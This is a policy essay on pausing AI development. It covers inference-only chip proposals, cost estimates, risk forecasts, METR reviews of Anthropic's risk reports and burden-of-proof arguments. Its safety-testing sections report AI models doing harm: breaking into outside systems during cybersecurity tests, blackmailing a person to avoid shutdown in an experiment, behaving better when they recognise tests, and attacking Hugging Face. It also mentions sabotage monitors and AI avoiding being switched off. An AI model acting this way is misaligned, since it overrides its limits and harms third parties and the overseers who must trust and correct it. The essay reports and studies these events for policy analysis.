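In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new AI models. They would make inference-only chips instead, which can run a finished model but are practically useless for training one. (Inference is the work a model does when it answers a request.)

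Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in a newspaper article, published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They think governments could enforce it because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Governments would register existing training chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and gradually retire them. In an interview with Nautilus, the statistician William Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise as something else. The plan assumes that the United States and China would both want to pause if each could be sure the other was pausing too.

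The argument about cost depends on which AI activities could continue. Existing models would stay on sale, so countries would keep the economic benefits of using them. Declared research projects could still train models at internationally governed sites. The philosopher Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips could run existing models very efficiently.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) provides some independent support for that last claim. It explains that ordinary AI chips have a lot of calculating power but too little memory. While a model is writing an answer, the chip uses less than a tenth of its calculating power. A chip designed only for inference wouldn't need as much.

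The most extreme design permanently etches a single model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which holds a small language model. It produces about 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. Few companies want to buy such chips while better models keep appearing, because the chip goes out of date with its model. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would largely remove this drawback.

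Building a model permanently into a chip creates its own safety problem. According to *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, an article on the Finnish electronics site ETN, nobody can correct or replace the model without making a new chip. The HC1 does have some memory for small adjustments, according to AI Central. A company could also run a separate filter on other hardware, much as Anthropic added a classifier to Fable. But if someone found a serious flaw in a model already built into millions of chips, the owners might have to throw the chips away. Chips that can load any approved model would avoid this, though preventing people from training on them would probably be harder.

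The authors also concede that better training methods would gradually reduce the number of chips a cheat needs, and that governments might fail to find enough of the existing chips or lose patience with the agreement. They concede too that companies that already had a leading model would become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. The pause would deprive those companies of their next product but protect their current one from competition for a decade, so some of them might benefit overall.

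Their customers would pay for that protection through higher prices. Chipmakers would lose their market for training chips, and a start-up that planned to overtake the leaders would lose its business plan. Patients would lose the most if they needed treatments that only a better model could have found.

How the government retires old chips also matters on a rights-based account. A ban on making new training chips mostly affects chips that nobody owns yet. If officials make a company scrap chips it bought lawfully last year, they destroy most of their value. Officials could instead let the old chips wear out under supervision, which would preserve most of that value for the owners but require more inspections.

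A shorter pause involves the same choices. Suppose a developer expects to earn $60 billion next year from its existing models and $20 billion from a new one, and has agreed to spend $15 billion on computing power for training. Ignoring its other costs, how much it loses depends heavily on the details of the restriction.

| What the government orders for one year | Developer's loss |
|---|---|
| No training, and the training chips stand idle | $20 billion |
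| No training, but the developer earns $8 billion by using those chips to serve customers | $12 billion |
| No training, but the developer has enough notice to cancel the $15 billion of spending | $5 billion |
| No training, and a shutdown of all existing models | $80 billion |

The first three orders stop the same training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule like the second, which would temporarily require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. If every developer did this at once, the price of using AI would fall and the $8 billion would shrink, but customers would gain much of what the developers lost.

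Advance notice of a restriction is valuable because developers commit to spending years ahead. Anthropic's filings show nearly $901 billion of committed spending through 2045, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shares Climb With AI Trade Rally on Huang’s Return*. Spread evenly over nineteen years, that would be about $47 billion a year, and a pause wouldn't cancel the payments. If a government can achieve the same safety with a cheaper restriction but picks a more expensive one, neither a welfare-based nor a rights-based account can justify the added loss.

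### How to measure the cost of a one-year pause

None of this evidence comes from a compulsory year-long pause. The best study of such a pause would have to start before the pause itself.

Its first part would be an experiment on users, which a developer could run today. When the developer finishes a new model, it would give randomly chosen groups of customers access at once and make the others wait a year. The difference in what the two sets of customers produce would be the cost of a year's delay. Suppose workers with the new model produce $300 more in a year than those without it, after subtracting the cost of running the model, and 50 million people would have used it. Delaying that model by a year then costs about $15 billion.

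The groups should be whole regions or industries, because a law firm that gets the model early might take clients from one that has to wait. Comparing the two firms would make those clients look like a gain to society. The customers would also have to agree to take part, and hospitals that urgently needed the model should be left out of the experiment.

The developers' own losses are harder to measure, because there are too few developers for a randomised experiment. Before legislators vote on the pause, several independent forecasters should each publish two forecasts for every developer, one with a pause and one without. This would avoid FutureSearch's problem, since both forecasts would use the same information about everything else. If the pause went ahead, researchers could compare each developer's results with its no-pause forecasts. The forecasters should also predict results for similar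 technology companies that the pause wouldn't affect. If those companies all did 10 per cent worse than predicted, the pause probably didn't cause the first 10 percentage points of the developers' shortfall.

The developers would meanwhile give researchers confidential monthly records of idle chips, cancelled contracts, job cuts and customers lost to rivals. The records should start with the first credible news of the pause, since investors and staff react before a law takes effect. They should continue for at least two years after the pause ends, to show which losses reverse. Researchers could then subtract rivals' gains from the developers' losses to estimate the loss to society, and separately calculate the share of wealth or income that founders, employees and shareholders had lost.

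Delayed discoveries would be the hardest harm to measure. If a better model helps one laboratory in 10,000 find an important drug, an experiment with 500 laboratories probably won't include such a discovery. Researchers could instead measure how much sooner ordinary drug projects pass each stage of testing when scientists have the newer model, and use that to estimate how many patients a year's delay would harm.

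## What evidence would show that the risk is great enough?

To decide whether to order a pause, officials would need to know more than its exact cost. They would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm it would do and how far the pause would reduce that danger. They would also have to decide how much prevented harm justifies overriding whatever right the developer has.

People often treat these questions as one. Someone who calls the risk "too high" may think that a catastrophe is likely or that even a small chance of one is intolerable. Two people who agree on both points can still disagree about a pause, because one expects it to make AI safer and the other expects rivals to keep developing AI.

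### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. When the panel began in 2025, it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

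| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the risk for only one pace of progress, so an overall forecast has to combine them. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30 per cent chance and slow progress 70 per cent, ignoring anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 4.4 per cent.

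Even the smallest figure in the table, a 0.08 per cent chance of losing a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people), amounts to 640,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth $64 billion, more than the $50 billion cost of the pause in the earlier cost-benefit example. On a welfare-based account, someone who accepts the median expert's forecast should therefore worry more about whether a pause would reduce the risk at all than about whether the risk is large enough.

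A median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In an earlier project, the same institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried half, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical half, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The participants expected even that to close about a twentieth of the gap.

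Estimates of the risk also depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans being unable to control AI. That group's median was 10 per cent, even though an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause.

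A single forecasting question can also cover harms of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million of damage, so one qualifying event could be 200 times as bad as another. The forecasts suggest that serious accidents are coming, but they are little help in judging whether a $50 billion pause would be worth its cost.

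Some insiders are far more worried than the panel. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40 per cent, but called this "very approximate vibes" that change from day to day. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The average opinion in the field is therefore probably more pessimistic than a neutral group's would be with the same information, but insiders also see evidence that outsiders don't.

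### What METR could confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, called it "very unlikely" that the company's models had undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims their developers didn't intend. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that the company had previously rated it "very low". Anthropic gave no number for either rating, so a reader can't tell whether the danger doubled or rose a hundredfold.

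METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

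A risk can be probably low even though nobody has ruled out that it is high. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is one in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100. The most likely figure is one in 100,000, but the average is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the 10 per cent chance that the risk is higher. Officials who act on expected harm have to use the average. They also can't rely on the October verdict for long, since a risk that is low because of a model's limited abilities may rise with the next model.

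METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its arguments. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but it is only available after a release.

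In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also published a longer study, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that AI at the company was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

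Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that study. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said full disclosure could show other companies how to speed up. His concern is serious, but sceptics have little reason to change their minds if they are told only that secret data support an alarming conclusion. Letting a regulator inspect the data in confidence would solve part of this problem.

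### Why a test score isn't a probability

Suppose testers find that a model takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of their scenarios. To turn this into a probability of catastrophe, they would have to estimate how often similar situations arise in real use, how often safeguards would fail to stop the action, and how often an unstopped action would do enormous damage. If each estimate could be ten times too low, the final figure could be a thousand times too low.

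Past failures are hard to turn into a failure rate because the rate depends on which records are counted. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three break-ins to other organisations' real systems, or one in 47,000. The search had missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which makes the same behaviour look about 2,500 times rarer. Neither rate measures the chance that next year's model will break into something important.

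Some tests exaggerate the danger because researchers design them to provoke bad behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of an invented man who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers kept removing harmless options until the model blackmailed him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this type for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The researchers replied that they wanted to show what a model could do. That is a fair defence, but it means their results don't measure how often models would behave this way.

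Other tests may understate the danger. Anthropic says one limit of its own assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also warns that scores can depend on small details, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

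Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should stop exchanging precise-looking probabilities and examine the steps by which a disaster could happen. This is good advice for choosing safeguards, but a government still can't avoid numbers altogether. The $50 billion pause would break even by cutting the risk of 10 million deaths by 0.05 percentage points. A government that weighs only welfare and rejects the pause is acting as if the cut were smaller than that, even if no one has written down an estimate.

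### Would a pause reduce the danger or only move it?

A pause that delayed every danger by exactly one year would lower the chance of a catastrophe before 2030, because it would push a year of danger past that date, but it would hardly change the chance of one this century. To judge a pause, forecasters should therefore estimate the risk up to the point where AI reaches a given level of ability, however long that takes.

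*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these problems arise.

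Researchers could test part of this without any pause by taking safeguards developed on an older model and applying them unchanged to a newer one. If the safeguards miss 5 per cent of attacks on the old model and 8 per cent on the new one, lessons from current models probably carry over to future ones. If they miss 40 per cent on the new one, a year spent perfecting safeguards on current models might only postpone the problem.

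A company that pauses could also state in advance what it expects to achieve. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Thomas, who says he would use the time for better ways to understand what happens inside models, stronger outside audits and investigations of individual incidents, among other things. Evaluators could turn such plans into measurable goals, such as raising the share of planted sabotage attempts that monitors catch from 70 to 90 per cent. Anthropic's delay of pretraining until January would be much better evidence about pauses if outsiders recorded the company's goals at the start and checked at the end whether it had met them.

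Progress inside the paused companies isn't enough if development moves elsewhere. Suppose careful companies would build the first critically capable model at a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a year's pause would lower that to 1.6 per cent. But the pause creates a 30 per cent chance that a less careful developer gets there first, at a 3 per cent risk. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.02 per cent, slightly higher than without the pause. If the chance of being overtaken were 10 per cent, it would fall to 1.74 per cent. Regulators would therefore have to track whether rivals were buying more chips, hiring the paused companies' researchers or bringing forward their releases.

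### Which events should trigger a restriction?

Because probabilities are so uncertain, a law or company policy can name an observable event that triggers a restriction. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of four areas. Companies had earlier published triggers for themselves. Senator Sanders quoted some of these in a letter to three chief executives, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

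| Proposed by | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | Unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research | Government may block the release |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Models advance faster than the company can comply with its safety procedures | Company pauses training, delays release or both |
| Meta, 2025 | A model reaches a "critical" level of risk that the company can't reduce | Company stops development |
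| OpenAI, 2025 | A model's abilities reach a "critical" level | Company halts development until it has strong safeguards |

Sanders argued that the critical moment had arrived and that the companies should keep their word. OpenAI classified its Astra model as critical, locked it down and took further precautions. But according to Mowshowitz, the company wasn't interested in an extended pause. A trigger that applies only "until" safeguards are strong enough leaves the most important judgement, whether they are strong enough, to the company that wants to continue.

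Anthropic has since replaced its 2023 commitment with a more flexible policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises an exchange in which Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, because a test written in 2023 might now stop harmless models or miss dangerous ones. But a company is most likely to find its rule outdated when following it would be expensive. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research before the August report, and METR and the company still disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed it.

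In September, Amodei called for a slowdown because of two warning signs: AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could hijack computers across the whole internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he also suggested a possible "speed limit" on how fast AI may improve itself. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of speed, which is difficult to establish. Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, a company could be well within a limit of twice that pace or far beyond it.

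The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the situation is already so dangerous that each company should stop improving its models, even if it has to stop alone. He argues that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to agree, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

Triggers for restrictions still depend on a moral judgement. Outside testers can report that a model helps amateurs complete a third more of the steps towards making a virus, but their tests can't establish whether that much help is "unacceptable".

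### How many lives justify breaking a rule?

*Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, examined when people accept sacrificing one person to save five. On average, 81 per cent accepted diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, while only 51 per cent accepted pushing a man in front of it. Diverting the trolley was more acceptable in every country. The participants volunteered online, so the percentages don't represent whole populations. Still, the pattern suggests that most people care about whether someone is used as a means to save others, which would count more against seizing a model than against pausing its training.

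To find a threshold, researchers have to vary how many lives are saved and lost. Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues did this in four studies, reported in *Beyond Killing One to Save Five* (2023). Participants' judgements followed the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, not the difference between them, which supports Zamir and Medina's multiplicative rule over their additive one. Participants also treated a chance of killing several people much like the certainty of killing proportionally fewer, but they didn't treat a chance of *saving* people the same way. A safety pause is certain to impose a cost but has only a small chance of saving many lives, so public judgements about it may not follow expected harm.

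In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied a choice closer to regulation. Participants imagined a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. They named the highest vaccine risk they would accept for their own child. Many would not accept a risk close to 9 in 10,000, and those reluctant participants accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average. They wanted the vaccine to prevent roughly two deaths for each one it caused, a multiplier of 2. Nagel suggested a threshold of fifty lives for deliberately killing someone.

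People who say that no benefit could justify certain acts may also be less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many gave up this position when the harm was small or unlikely enough, or after they had tried to think of exceptions.

These experiments all concern death or other serious harms, not a company's right to sell a product. At most, they suggest that the multiplier for commercial rights should be well below the one for killing.

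### Polls without a price

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 American adults about AI rules. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This shows broad support for caution, but not how great people think the risk must be to justify the rules. Someone who would accept a week's delay gives the same answer as someone who would accept ten years, and so does someone who thinks the danger is tiny but expects the rules to have no drawbacks.

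A more useful poll would state both the price and the benefit. If American households shared the cost of the $50 billion pause equally, each would pay about $380. Pollsters could give respondents this figure, describe the reduction in risk, and vary the price at random to find the price at which support falls below half.

That would measure what people would pay for safety, but not how much weight they give to a developer's rights. To measure that weight, researchers could tell all respondents that a pause would cost AI companies $50 billion, and vary how much it would reduce the risk. Half would read that the companies had agreed to the pause, and half that the government would impose it. Suppose most people in the first group supported the pause once it cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, but most in the second did so only once it cut the risk by 0.075 points. Since the loss is the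 same in both versions, the difference would reflect the companies' lack of consent and imply a multiplier of 1.5.

But people find such small probabilities hard to judge. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If respondents react the same way to 0.05 and 0.075 percentage points, the experiment won't find a meaningful threshold. Researchers could make the figures easier to grasp by describing them as expected deaths, and check whether people still agree with their answers after discussing them.

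Suppose the experiment worked and the multiplier was 1.5. Nozick would see no reason for a government to use it, because a right doesn't weaken when most people want to override it. A utilitarian would count what people are willing to pay and how angry they would be at an unfair order, but needn't accept their view of what is fair. For Cook, who wants to build thresholds from people's considered judgements, this is the right kind of evidence if the respondents have thought carefully. Rawls would also start from considered judgements, but would revise those that conflicted with principles people accepted on reflection.

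Public opinion matters in a different way to those who, like Häggström, ask for democratic consent to the risk. Voters can consent to a risk even if they are bad at estimating it, just as a patient can consent to surgery without being able to calculate the odds. Answering an opinion poll doesn't amount to consent, because the respondents aren't deciding anything.

### Who has to prove what?

METR's October review found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, but METR's best guess was that the risk is low. On this evidence, Anthropic can't show that its models are safe and the government can't show that they are dangerous, so the decision depends on which of them bears the burden of proof.

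Amodei's June essay contains both standards. He writes that the government should block models that don't meet high standards of safety, as it does with aeroplanes, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the power he then describes applies when officials determine that a model presents unacceptable risks, which puts the burden on the government. Only the first standard would block a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous.

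The choice matters most when estimates are far apart. Suppose sceptics put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people at 0.02 per cent, and worried experts put it at 2 per cent. Both groups agree that a pause costing $50 billion would reduce that chance by a tenth. The pause has to prevent more than $50 billion of harm if it infringes no right, or more than $75 billion if it infringes a right with a multiplier of 1.5.

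| How officials treat the two estimates | Harm prevented | Justified if no right is infringed? | Justified with a multiplier of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government must prove its case to the sceptics | $2 billion | No | No |
| The developer must prove its case to the worried experts | $200 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Officials take the ordinary average, 1.01% | $101 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Officials take the geometric mean, 0.2% | $20 billion | No | No |
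| Officials think the worried experts have a 30% chance of being right | $61 billion | Yes | No |

The geometric mean is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one. Forecasters sometimes prefer it because a single extreme answer affects it less. Here, this seemingly technical choice of average decides whether the pause goes ahead. The last row shows that officials should pause if they think the worried experts have at least a 37 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 24 per cent if the developer's right is left out.

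Developers can reasonably bear much of the burden of proof, because they run the tests, hold the records and profit from the release. Anthropic's redactions show how little outsiders can prove without a developer's cooperation. If the government always had to prove the danger, a company could avoid restrictions by not looking for it. Officials should still have to identify a credible danger first, since no developer can prove that a model is perfectly safe. The developer should then answer with evidence that independent evaluators can examine.

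The amount of evidence officials need should also depend on the measure they propose. Suppose a narrower measure, such as keeping a new model off the internet until outside testers have examined it, would remove the same tenth of the danger for $1 billion. On the sceptics' estimate, it would prevent $2 billion of harm, which is enough even with a multiplier of 1.5. Officials could order it without first deciding which group of experts is right. They would need better evidence for a longer and more expensive pause.
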